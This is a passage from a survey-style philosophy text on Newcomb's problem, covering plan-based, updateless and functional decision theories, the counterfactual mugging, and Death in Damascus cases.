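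The polar bears make it easier to believe that she had a commitment on Tuesday, but that doesn't explain why she should act on it. By Wednesday, the commitment and the forecast are both in the past. If she can still depart from the commitment, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more, whichever commitment she had. If she can't, she no longer seems to have a choice. Spohn avoids this dilemma by treating the early decision as the one to assess for rationality, but two-boxers will ask why that should be so when she is deliberating now.

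### Decisions that extend over time

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to remove the weak part by denying that a decision happens at a single moment. In their version, the predictor interviews each contestant before she comes on stage. They argue that a person's choice is rational only if it coheres with her other beliefs, desires and habits of reasoning. The predictor picks up on these in the interview, and they also lead to the contestant's choice. Viger, Hoefer and Viger therefore regard everything from the interview to the taking of the boxes as one process.

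Viger and colleagues compare one-boxing to the follow-through in a golf swing. The follow-through can't influence the ball, which has already left the club, but instructors insist on it because a golfer can't hit the ball well without swinging in a way that ends in a good follow-through. A golfer with an injured shoulder might reason by dominance that she has either hit the ball well or she hasn't, and that in both cases stopping now would be better for her shoulder. But if she plans to stop, she will hit one bad shot after another. Viger and colleagues think that two-boxers make the same mistake. They offer their view as a friendly amendment to Spohn's. On their version, the common cause is the first stage of the decision process, so nobody needs to have finished deciding before she hears of the boxes.

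The account does distinguish cases that CDT treats alike. If a contestant falls ill and sends a friend on stage in her place, Viger and colleagues agree that the friend should take both boxes, since the predictor never interviewed her. A causal decision theorist would advise the original contestant to take both boxes too.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects to both Spohn and Viger et al. that people can think again after the forecast and reach a quite different conclusion from the one they held before it. Neal, who recommends two-boxing unless the predictor works by simulating the participant's thoughts, makes this freedom a defining condition of the problem. He means freedom in the ordinary sense, which doesn't require a participant's choice to be undetermined. He also insists that participants have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the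 boxes, because any earlier thinking might have influenced the forecast.

Viger and colleagues anticipate some of this. They grant that a contestant may change her mind several times after the interview, but say that a last-minute change of heart will have left signs that the predictor noticed. That explains how the forecast can be accurate even though she reconsiders. It doesn't show that her reconsidering influences the forecast, which a causal argument for one-boxing needs to show. The golf analogy fails at the same point. A golfer may be physically unable to strike the ball well without following through, but the contestant can take the second box.

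Viger and colleagues' appeal to coherence has a further problem. One of their contestants is a philosophy student who accepts the dominance argument and takes both boxes. Her choice fits her beliefs, her training and what she said in the interview. If rationality is coherence with one's psychological history, her choice seems rational, and switching to one box at the last moment would be incoherent. They say that she ought to commit herself to one box at the outset, but this conclusion relies on the premise that a rational agent does whatever reliably gets the most money, which does not follow from coherence alone.

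The difficulty is worse if the predictor acts before the agent is born. Viger and colleagues say that such a predictor foresees a chain of causes running from the remote past to the choice, and that only the very end of the chain is part of the agent's own thinking. The common cause is then no longer a stage of her decision and resembles the background factor in Eells's account, which he thought gave her no reason to take one box.

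### Updateless decision theory

The writers discussed so far look for something in the agent's past that can stand in for a plan, but Wei Dai's proposal, later known as updateless decision theory, does not need such a stand-in. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, he asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code and receives an input X, a string that encodes all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output Y, its decision.

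McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a formal version of the procedure, drawing on this post and a sequel. Before looking at any input, the algorithm considers every function f that maps possible inputs to outputs. For each one it calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where E is a possible course of events, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the weight that E receives if the algorithm implements f. It picks the function f* with the highest total. When the input X arrives, it returns f*(X). It never revises the weights in light of X, which is why the theory is "updateless". Such functions are policies in the sense that Meacham's strategies are, so the procedure is very close to the evidential version of cohesive theory in the cases so far. Dai's theory also includes an idea about what depends on an algorithm's output, which functional decision theory develops.

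*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that an agent who wants to act as she would ideally have precommitted to act must both choose among policies and stop conditioning on what she has observed. Choosing among policies does not by itself make her updateless. If an agent in Transparent Newcomb updates on seeing the million in front of her and then compares policies, she will still find the policy of taking both boxes $1,000 better.

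In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein argue that agents who select policies do better whenever the two methods disagree. A policy can be to respond to each observation exactly as an ordinary agent would, so an agent who selects policies has all the ordinary agent's options and some others. This shows that the best policy is at least as good on average as the ordinary agent's responses, judged beforehand, but it leaves open what to say to someone who already knows she is in a case where the policy does badly.

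### The counterfactual mugging

According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov had described such a case, the *counterfactual mugging*, a few months earlier, in March 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, provided you would have paid $100 had it landed tails. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. You first hear of this when the predictor tells you that the coin has landed tails and asks for the money.

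If the predictor never makes mistakes, the two policies have these values before the toss:

Pay on tails: ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

Refuse on tails: ½ × $0 + ½ × $0 = $0

After the toss, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so followers of both CDT and EDT refuse, while an updateless agent pays. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that followers of CDT and EDT would see the value of agreeing to pay if someone asked them beforehand.

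The case is harder than Transparent Newcomb, where the agent who leaves $1,000 behind can see the million that her policy has earned her. Here the agent who pays gets nothing and knows she never will. The benefit goes to a version of her that would have existed if the coin had landed the other way. Even if she had resolved on Sunday to pay on tails, she might not do it. McClennen's resolute chooser would hand over the $100. Gauthier's 1994 agent would judge that single commitment and refuse, because keeping it leaves her $100 worse off than if she had never made it.

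*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent game with no predictor. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and she does better if the other player doesn't think it is high. If it is low, she is tempted to show it. But if she would show a low card, refusing to show her card reveals that it is high. To hide a high card, she must therefore also hide a low one, even though showing it would help her. An updateless agent can do this. Most people can understand why a card player would adopt such a policy, even if they wouldn't pay the mugger. The card game may seem easier partly because people expect to play more than one hand, in which case ordinary concern for future hands would explain the secrecy.

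### Whose probabilities, and from what moment?

If an agent never actually made a plan, a theory on which she should follow the one she would have made must specify when she would have made it and with what beliefs. Meacham considers three candidates for the initial probabilities in his formula. They could be the first probabilities the agent ever had, but he finds this uncomfortable because privileging her first beliefs over, say, her last seems arbitrary. He prefers what he calls *ur-priors*, the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence. A third possibility, which he credits to Dennis Whitcomb, is the initial probabilities of an ideal subject in her situation.

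The advice can depend on the agent's initial probabilities. In a footnote, Meacham imagines an agent whose initial probabilities include the contents of the opaque box. For example, she might have been certain from the start that the million is there, with a predictor that is 99% accurate.

| Starting point | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both | Advice of the evidential cohesive theory |
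|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual first probabilities | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Take both |
| Her probabilities without any evidence | $990,000 | $11,000 | Take one |

She is the same person with the same boxes in front of her, and both starting points come before her choice. Meacham uses the footnote to argue that an evidential decision theorist who takes both boxes here avoids the complaint about riches, since she never expected one-boxing to make her richer. That seems right, but it means a defender of plan-based one-boxing can't simply appeal to "the plan she would have made at the start". If the start is her actual first moment, a fact she happened to know then can overturn the plan to one-box, though someone who learned the same fact a day later would keep to that plan.

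Ur-priors avoid this kind of accident, but they make her choice depend on probabilities that may never have been hers. Some philosophers hold that there is a single correct set of ur-priors for everyone. Others allow different people to have different ones, so two agents who now agree about everything could have different best plans. Suppose that the counterfactual mugging is one possible world, and that another contains no mugger but a benefactor who tosses a fair coin and, on heads, gives $10,000 to anyone who *would refuse* the mugger. The policy of refusing is worth $5,000 in the benefactor's world and nothing in the mugger's, while the policy of paying is worth $4,950 in the mugger's world and nothing in the benefactor's. An agent whose ur-priors make the two worlds equally likely should refuse to pay, and one whose ur-priors make the mugger's world more likely by more than about 1%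 should pay. Both have now met the mugger and are certain that no benefactor exists, yet they act differently because, with no evidence, they would have assigned the benefactor different probabilities.

Updateless decision theory has the same difficulty in a stronger form, because all evaluation happens before the agent receives any input. *Embedded Agency* calls it an elegant solution to a fairly broad class of problems, but says that it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. An idealized agent whose initial probabilities cover all possibilities meets this condition. But a person who has never imagined predictors or boxes of money has no earlier self who foresaw them. To determine what she would have planned, we have to invent a better-informed earlier self and specify how much that self knew.

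### Policy-based causal decision theory

Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford thesis, tries to answer the question without ur-priors. Barnett takes up a point of Greene's: when people reason about Newcomb's problem from before the forecast, they are adopting an earlier position in *time*, and they have no need to throw away their evidence as well. On Barnett's theory, the agent keeps most of her current beliefs and asks what would follow causally if she had a different policy. The expected utility of an act a is

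EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(π_a)) · U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. π_a is the policy of being the kind of agent who does a in the present problem, and Cr stands for the agent's probabilities. The *do* operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means supposing that an intervention sets her policy to π_a, then tracing the effects forward while leaving earlier causes unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, her policy influences both the forecast and her act, so the policy of one-boxing scores higher. Barnett believes the theory is probably equivalent to Spohn's but specifies the common cause more exactly.

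One of Barnett's examples shows why an agent shouldn't always do her part in the best overall plan. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you. If you preregistered last year, you get $100 off. The best plan was to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50, but you can't remember whether you preregistered. If the probability that you did is p, joining is worth 50p − 50(1 − p), or 100p − 50, so you should join only if p is at least one half. If you just carried out the second half of the best plan, you would join even if you had almost certainly skipped the first half. You would be taking your past compliance with the plan for granted, much as Meacham's alcoholic did with her future compliance. Barnett avoids this by counting two policies as different only if they differ about the act the agent is now considering, so whether you preregistered is treated as something you are unsure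 about.

A policy can influence only what comes after it, so the theory still needs an account of when the policy begins to exist. Barnett proposes that the policy is the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For an artificial agent this is its original source code, perhaps pseudocode on a napkin, and for a human being it is some collection of neurons. The agent has no control over anything before that point. It seems to follow that if the predictor made the prediction before her birth, she should take both boxes, as in the causal version of cohesive theory.

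The location of the policy also determines which observations she should ignore. Barnett considers the counterfactual mugging with a payment of $5 and a prize of $1,000,000. If the agent takes into account that the coin landed tails, she refuses to pay. If she treats the coin as though it could still land either way, the policy of paying is worth $499,997.50, so she pays. Under Barnett's rule, she should disregard what she has observed about events between forming her policy and acting, so she pays. She would not pay a swindler who kept tossing the coin until it landed tails, because paying would then never bring a reward. Barnett admits to having no compelling argument for paying in this case, but defends the rule with the example of Parfit's hitchhiker, who gets out of the desert only if, once home, he will disregard the fact that he is already there.

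This answers the question about probabilities more precisely than Meacham does, but some of the arbitrariness returns. On Barnett's rule, it matters whether the mugger tossed the coin before or after the relevant neurons were in place, although the agent knows the result in either case and the offer is the same. It is also not obvious when a person's decision procedure begins. Barnett worries about a version of the smoking story in which a brain lesion causes both smoking and cancer. If the lesion is part of the agent's policy, the theory would imply that she controls it and, wrongly, that she should not smoke. Barnett thinks the lesion merely influences her policy, but concedes that where to draw the line in general "appears worryingly arbitrary".

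Because the policy is a physical thing, its history matters too. Suppose two students each build an agent, and the agents play a prisoner's dilemma with each other. If both students copied the same algorithm from a professor's whiteboard, the writing on the whiteboard is the policy of both agents, so each agent can treat its choice as influencing the other's and should cooperate. If the students happened to write the same algorithm independently, neither agent's policy influences the other's, and on Barnett's theory each should betray the other, even though the two programs are identical.

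## Functional decision theory, or choosing the output of one's decision procedure

Contrary to Barnett's view, functional decision theory (FDT) implies that the two students' agents should cooperate even though the students wrote the same algorithm independently. Two programs that compute the same function on the same input must give the same answer, wherever they came from, so neither agent can cooperate or defect alone.

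An agent who follows FDT regards her choice as the output of a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, desires and observations as input and returns an act. She asks which output would have the best results, counting everything that depends on it. An accurate forecast of her choice depends on that output, so she takes one box in Newcomb's problem. She need not have made a plan, and it makes no difference whether the predictor made the forecast yesterday or before she was born.

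### Origins

FDT grew out of Dai's updateless decision theory and Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (2010), which were mostly discussed outside academic philosophy. Timeless decision theory already had agents choose as though they were determining the output of an abstract computation, but those agents would refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging.

One of Yudkowsky's arguments from 2010 uses the story in which a hidden condition causes both smoking and cancer while smoking itself is harmless. Two-boxers often compare taking one box to giving up smoking in that story, since each is a sign of good fortune but doesn't cause it. Yudkowsky imagines offering a causal decision theorist two commitments. She can commit to one box before the predictor makes the forecast, or to not smoking before the cancer spreads. As Yudkowsky and Soares retell it, she would eagerly accept the first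 and reject the second, which would deprive her of a pleasure without improving her chances of survival. So even by her own standards, predictors and diseases differ in a way that matters to decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares think the difference is that a predictor reasons about what she will choose and a disease does not. Causal decision theorists will give their usual reply, that only the commitment influences the forecast.

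Yudkowsky and Soares gave the theory its present name and a formal statement in 2017. Schwarz reports in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. The theory reached the academic literature in 2020, when Levinstein and Soares presented a shorter version in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*. They name Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier among those who had related ideas.

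It is unclear whether Benjamin Levinstein, the one academic philosopher among these authors, still accepts the theory. An undated University of Illinois department profile, *Ben Levinstein*, describes him as a proponent of FDT "(on some days)". The profile lists funding from an FTX grant program that collapsed in 2022, so it is probably several years old. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a hostile post on the Effective Altruism Forum, originally called him the only academic decision theorist to adopt FDT. Its author later added a correction saying that he doesn't accept it, but gives no source. Levinstein's later work is noncommittal. Isaacs and Levinstein mention FDT as a theory that agrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem, and say that its flaws, "whatever they may be", are not the ones they find in EDT.

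### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Both papers introduce FDT with a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, know the same things and reason the same way. Each must cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with cooperating in place of taking one box and the twin in place of the predictor. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

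A causal decision theorist defects, because her choice cannot influence her twin's and defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000. An evidential decision theorist cooperates, because her cooperation is strong evidence that her twin is cooperating too.

An agent who follows FDT also cooperates, but for a different reason. She and her twin are working through the same reasoning, and she asks how that reasoning should conclude. If the conclusion is to cooperate, both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If it is to defect, both defect and she gets $1,000. She doesn't consider the case where she defects and her twin cooperates, because a single function can't return different outputs for the same input.

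Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, you can be fairly sure the other does too, although no signal passes between them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behavior *subjunctively depends* on it. If the function had given a different output, both systems would have behaved differently.

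Subjunctive dependence doesn't require a common cause. If human beings and aliens built calculators without any contact or shared history of arithmetic, the displays would still agree on the same sum. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever a calculator shows, what she writes depends on the sum both causally and subjunctively. A coincidental match isn't enough for subjunctive dependence. If the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink.

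Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT by saying that it is to subjunctive dependence as CDT is to causal dependence. A causal decision theorist imagines changing her act and everything it causes, while holding the rest of the world fixed. Someone who follows FDT instead imagines changing the output of her decision function and everything that depends on that output, while holding the rest fixed. In the smoking story, the hidden condition doesn't depend on what her decision function returns, so she holds it fixed and smokes, as a causal decision theorist would.

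### The formula

Levinstein and Soares begin with conditionals of the form "if my algorithm, given this input, were to return act *a*, the world would be in state *s*". The agent assigns probabilities to these and uses them to weigh the possible outcomes. To make the conditionals easier to work with, *Cheating Death in Damascus* then replaces them with the *do* operator that Barnett also uses. The official formula is

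U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P,G) = a)) · u(o[a,s])

The sum runs over the possible states of the world, s. The act being evaluated, a, and the state together fix an outcome, o[a,s], and u is the utility the agent assigns to it. P is her probability function. G is a graph, a set of variables joined by arrows, that represents her beliefs about what depends on what. It resembles the causal graphs that CDT uses but also has arrows for logical influence. FDT(P,G) is the variable for the output of her own decision procedure given P and G as inputs. The expression P(s | do(FDT(P,G) = a)) is therefore the probability of s supposing that something sets this output to a, with the effects followed along the arrows and everything else left unchanged.

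The formula for CDT is the same except that the agent intervenes on her act:

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(Act = a)) · u(o[a,s])

Levinstein and Soares summarize the difference with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." They add in a footnote that FDT still evaluates acts. An agent who follows FDT considers what would follow if the decision procedure she already has were to reach a different conclusion. Unlike Gauthier's early theory, which recommended dispositions, FDT doesn't recommend that she acquire one algorithm rather than another.

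The formula can look circular, since the agent works out her procedure's output using a variable that stands for that output. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she can have such a variable without knowing its value, just as she can write "the value of 6288 + 1048" before doing the sum. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to construct a program or data structure that contains an accurate description of itself.

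An agent may also be unsure which graph is correct. She then does the calculation for each graph, weights each result by the probability that the graph is correct, and adds up the weighted results. Levinstein and Soares leave this out of the main formula because the agent knows the graph in all their examples.

### Newcomb's problem in two graphs

In Newcomb's problem, the graphs for CDT and FDT have almost the same shape:

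CDT: act ← predisposition → prediction → contents of the opaque box

FDT: act ← output of FDT(P,G) → prediction → contents of the opaque box

In both graphs, the act and the contents of the box jointly determine the payoff. The prediction is usually right in both because the act and the prediction depend on the same variable. In CDT's graph that variable is the agent's predisposition to one-box or two-box, and in FDT's it is the output of her decision procedure.

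A causal decision theorist intervenes on the act, which cuts the arrow into it from her predisposition. No path runs forward from the act to the box, so the probability that the box is full stays the same. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever that probability is.

Yudkowsky and Soares call their follower of FDT Fiona. She intervenes one step further back, on the output of her procedure, and the effects run along both arrows. With a predictor that is 99% accurate, setting the output to "one box" makes the probability of a full box 0.99, and setting it to "both boxes" makes it 0.01:

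U(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

U(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

These are the same figures that EDT gives, because in this problem the act and the contents of the box are connected only through the agent's decision procedure. But an evidential decision theorist who is certain that she will take both boxes can't calculate the value of taking one, whereas Fiona can, because an intervention overrides whatever probability she gave to her own choice.

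Once Fiona has done this calculation, she knows that she will take one box, so she is 99% sure that the million is there. An obvious objection is that she should now take the extra $1,000 too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she would have to decide to do so by the same procedure. To imagine herself taking both boxes, she has to imagine the procedure returning "both boxes", and in that case the predictor would probably have left out the million. She refuses to imagine a different act while holding the forecast fixed, but she doesn't believe that her choice sends a signal into the past. They compare a two-boxer who holds the forecast fixed to someone who asks what would happen if a working calculator displayed 3159 for 6288 + 1048, even though the sum is still 7336.

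Fiona's one-boxing depends on how the predictor works. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and that the predictor looks only at eye color. A blue-eyed follower of FDT who knows this takes both boxes, because the color of her eyes doesn't depend on what her procedure returns. (An evidential decision theorist who knows the color of her own eyes would do so too, since her choice then tells her nothing new about the forecast.)

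### What the agent has already seen

In the opaque problem the agent sees nothing relevant before she chooses, but when the boxes are transparent, it matters how the formula treats what she sees. The notation in Levinstein and Soares (2020) leaves this open. They list observations among the inputs to the decision procedure but drop them from the formula to keep it short. They describe P as the agent's degrees of confidence, which would normally include her confidence that the box in front of her is full.

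Yudkowsky and Soares are more explicit. Their procedure has a third input, x, for the agent's observation history, and their general equation uses the variable FDT(P,G,x). A causal decision theorist who sees a full box conditions her probabilities on that fact. Fiona leaves P unchanged and uses the observation only to decide which variable to intervene on. She intervenes on her procedure's output for the input "full" if she sees a full box, and on its output for "empty" if she sees an empty one.

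In Transparent Newcomb, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full. Suppose that if she saw an empty box, she would take both and get $1,000. If she sets her decision procedure's output for "full" to "one box", an accurate predictor shows her a full box and she gets $1,000,000, while an inaccurate one shows her an empty box and she gets $1,000. If she sets it to "both boxes", an accurate predictor shows her an empty box and she gets $1,000, while an inaccurate one shows her a full box and she gets $1,001,000.

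U(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

U(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the agent leaves the $1,000 behind, even though she can see the million in the other box. Her calculation still gives weight to the possibility that the box is empty. She reasons that if her decision procedure returned "both boxes" on seeing a full box, she would probably have seen an empty one instead.

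This result no longer follows if she holds the observation fixed. If she first sets the output to "both boxes" and then conditions on the box being full, she considers only the rare cases in which the predictor made a mistake, and in those she gets $1,001,000. The same steps for "one box" give $1,000,000, so she takes both. Yudkowsky and Soares include her observation of a full box in their formula for this case, but their general equation requires them to ignore it, and they do so in the calculation that follows.

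She could also use an intermediate method, which is to update P on seeing the full box and *then* intervene on her output, letting the contents of the box change in response. If she had been certain that she would take one box, the full box shows that the predictor was right about her. If her procedure had returned "both boxes" instead, the same accurate predictor would have left the box empty, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing only $1,000. But the verdict now depends on how likely she had thought she was to one-box. If she had given herself less than about a 1% chance of one-boxing, the full box would be evidence that the predictor had made a mistake, and she would take both.

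The intermediate method and the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's equation give different answers in the counterfactual mugging. The coin has landed tails, and how it landed doesn't depend on anyone's decision procedure. If the agent updates on tails before she intervenes, the coin stays tails, and paying costs her $100. If she doesn't update P, the probability of heads is still one half, and the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950.

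| Treatment of what the agent sees | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it only to select the output to intervene on | $990,010 | $11,000 | Pay |
| Update on it, then intervene (agent who had been certain of one-boxing) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| Intervene, then hold it fixed | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Refuse |

Levinstein and Soares don't discuss Transparent Newcomb, but their treatment of XOR Blackmail rules out the last row and is compatible with the other two. The agent in that problem has received a threatening letter, but they sum over states in which nobody sent it, so they don't hold her observation fixed. A reader who has only the 2020 paper can conclude that Fiona would probably take one box in the transparent problem, but can't tell whether she would pay the mugger. The 2017 equation answers both questions.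 It also makes FDT updateless, so anyone who adopts it has to say where P comes from if it doesn't include what the agent has learned. Meacham faced the same question about his initial probabilities.

### Single outputs and whole policies

The equations in both papers evaluate one output at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that the agent compares policies in the version they prefer. Levinstein and Soares also say that their favored version differs in "a few more important" ways. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* thinks that the theory in the published 2020 paper works like the early form of updateless decision theory, and that the paper mentions the later form, which selects policies, only indirectly.

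The difference matters in the harsher version of the transparent problem, where the predictor fills the second box only for people who would leave the $1,000 behind whatever they see. Suppose Fiona expects to take both boxes in either case, which is worth $11,000. Changing only what she does on seeing a full box would lower the value to $10,990, because the predictor would still expect her to take both if the second is empty. Changing only what she does on seeing an empty box would lower it to $10,010. Making both changes would raise it to $990,000. An agent who evaluates one output at a time can therefore get stuck taking both boxes, which comparing whole policies would prevent.

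In an online discussion of the 2017 footnote, a reader suggests a natural repair, which is to add a variable to the graph for the agent's whole policy, with arrows to each of her separate outputs. The agent would then intervene on that variable.

### Compared with resolute choice and cohesive theory

McClennen's resolute chooser takes one box only if she resolved to do so beforehand. Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, takes one box even if she first hears of the predictor when she has to choose. She needs no earlier plan, because her reason is that the prediction depends on what her decision procedure outputs now. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such agents don't need to precommit, because they act as they would ideally have committed to act.

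If the resolute chooser does have time to plan, her behavior and Fiona's can be very similar. In the harsher transparent problem, the version of FDT that selects policies agrees with McClennen, and not with Gauthier, that an agent who sees an empty box should still leave the $1,000 behind. But in McClennen's theory the agent's reason for doing so comes from her past decision, which in FDT gives her no reason. If Fiona had resolved on Monday to take one box and then learned that the predictor had looked only at her eye color, the resolution would give her no reason to keep to it.

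Meacham's cohesive theory, like FDT, doesn't require the agent to have made a plan. Its evidential and causal versions both suppose that she follows a certain strategy, and neither refers to algorithms. FDT supposes that a function has a different output, so its defenders have to explain what in the world depends on that function. The table shows where this makes a difference for an agent who has made no plan and knows how the predictor works.

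| How the predictor made the forecast | Resolute choice | Cohesive theory, causal | Cohesive theory, evidential | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modeled her reasoning during her life | Both | One | One | One |
| Modeled her reasoning before she was born | Both | Both | One | One |
| Checked for a gene that is merely correlated with one-boxing | Both | Both | One | Both |

In the second row, FDT differs from the causal version of cohesive theory because subjunctive dependence isn't sensitive to time, as Levinstein and Soares say explicitly. In the third row, I assume only the usual statistical link, meaning that by her initial probabilities, following a one-boxing strategy is evidence that she has the gene. That link is enough for the evidential version but not for FDT, because she would have had the same genes whatever her procedure returned.

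### What the theory still lacks

A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so supposing that Fiona's procedure returns a different output means supposing something impossible. Levinstein and Soares say that the best version of FDT that they know of requires a theory of such suppositions, called *counterpossibles*, and that nobody has a complete one. It also requires an account of when two algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together, since most predictors would have only an approximate model of the agent. Without these, they concede, FDT "will remain underspecified in important respects".

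Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody knows how to work out the graph of subjunctive dependence from evidence, whereas Judea Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. They call the lack of such a method perhaps the largest open problem for the theory, and they regard it as technical rather than philosophical because people already reason fairly well about how others predict them.

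For an exact twin, none of this seems to matter much, as it is hard to see how two copies of one procedure could answer the same question differently. Newcomb's predictor is a less certain case. Levinstein and Soares *assume* that the forecast depends in some way on the agent's algorithm, and they draw an arrow from the algorithm to the forecast before calculating anything. Someone who doubts that assumption will leave the arrow out. The probability of a full box is then the same whatever Fiona's procedure returns, and by the same formula, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

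## The cases Levinstein and Soares bring against the standard theories

One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether the forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure, so Newcomb's problem can't show that FDT is right to assume it does. Levinstein and Soares accept that intuitions about the problem are too divided to settle anything. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, they argue instead from cases where they think the right answer is clearer, some of which count against CDT and others against EDT. If these cases make FDT the consensus theory, they say, one-boxing should become the consensus too. So their argument for one-boxing depends on whether these cases are less disputed than Newcomb's problem, and on whether FDT is the only theory that handles them well.

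### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought an old story about a man who meets Death into decision theory. In Levinstein and Soares's version, Death tells you in Damascus that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. You will survive if you and Death are in different cities, and you value your life at $1,000. Death chose his city yesterday by perfectly predicting yours, and he can't change his mind.

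| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist can take both boxes without knowing how likely the opaque box is to be full. Here she needs to know how likely Death is to be in Damascus, and that depends on what she expects to do. If she is 90% confident that she will stay, she is also 90% confident that Death is in Damascus, so staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. But as she leans toward fleeing, she becomes more confident that Death is in Aleppo, which makes staying look better. Philosophers call such problems *unstable*.

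Causal decision theorists usually respond with a model of deliberation from Brian Skyrms. The agent treats her own evaluations as evidence about what she will do. When an option looks better, she becomes somewhat more confident that she will choose it, revises her beliefs about Death, and evaluates her options again. She stops when neither option looks better. If q is her probability of staying, this happens when

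1,000(1 − q) = 1,000q − 1

which gives q = 0.5005. Both options are then worth $499.50.

Causalists disagree about the significance of this equilibrium. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, compares two accounts of it with his own. James Joyce holds that an agent must use all the relevant information freely available to her, including what she learns from deliberating, so she should choose only once she reaches the equilibrium, and may then pick either option. Frank Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational agent is in equilibrium from the start, and that she performs a *mixed* act, staying with probability 0.5005 and fleeing otherwise. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, defends the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that appeals to mixed acts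 often miscalculate expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account. Armendt thinks that CDT needs neither addition. On his view, CDT evaluates the options by the agent's beliefs at each moment, and if she has to stop deliberating early, she should do what looks best when she stops.

On all three accounts, a causal decision theorist may end up paying a dollar to die in Aleppo. Levinstein and Soares find this absurd, because she knows that Death will be wherever she goes. She will either receive nothing or lose $1, so the $499.50 does not predict her payoff. Fiona, who follows FDT, stays. She reasons that if her procedure returned "flee", Death would be in Aleppo and she would lose her life and a dollar, whereas if it returned "stay", she would lose only her life.

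The causalist can reply that anyone who dies, whether she fled or stayed, would have lived if she had done the opposite, so either choice was a reasonable attempt to escape. The theories differ by only a dollar here, so few people will change their minds over this case.

### Random Coin

Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) adds the option of randomizing your choice. In the version that Levinstein and Soares call Random Coin, fleeing is free, and for $1 you can also buy a truly indeterministic coin and use it to choose your city. Death can predict whether you will buy the coin but not how it will land, so buying it raises your chance of survival from zero to 50%.

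A causal decision theorist still won't buy the coin. For her, staying is worth $1,000 multiplied by the probability that Death is in Aleppo, and fleeing is worth $1,000 multiplied by the probability that he is in Damascus. These values add up to $1,000, so at least one is $500 or more. Wherever Death is, the coin has a 50% chance of sending her to the other city, so it is worth $500 minus its price, or $499. FDT and EDT also value the coin at $499, but they value both staying and fleeing at $0.

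Levinstein and Soares doubt that even committed causalists would turn down the coin. Lu argues in the undergraduate dissertation *On Dicing with Death* that they should, because an agent who can randomize in her head has no reason to pay for a coin. Levinstein and Soares rule this out by stipulating that Death can predict any mental coin toss, and Lu asks how an agent could believe that. If Death simulates a causal decision theorist's deliberation perfectly, he reaches the same tie between the cities that she does, and he can't learn from the simulation how she will break it. But something in her brain might determine how she breaks the tie without her knowledge, and Death might know about it.

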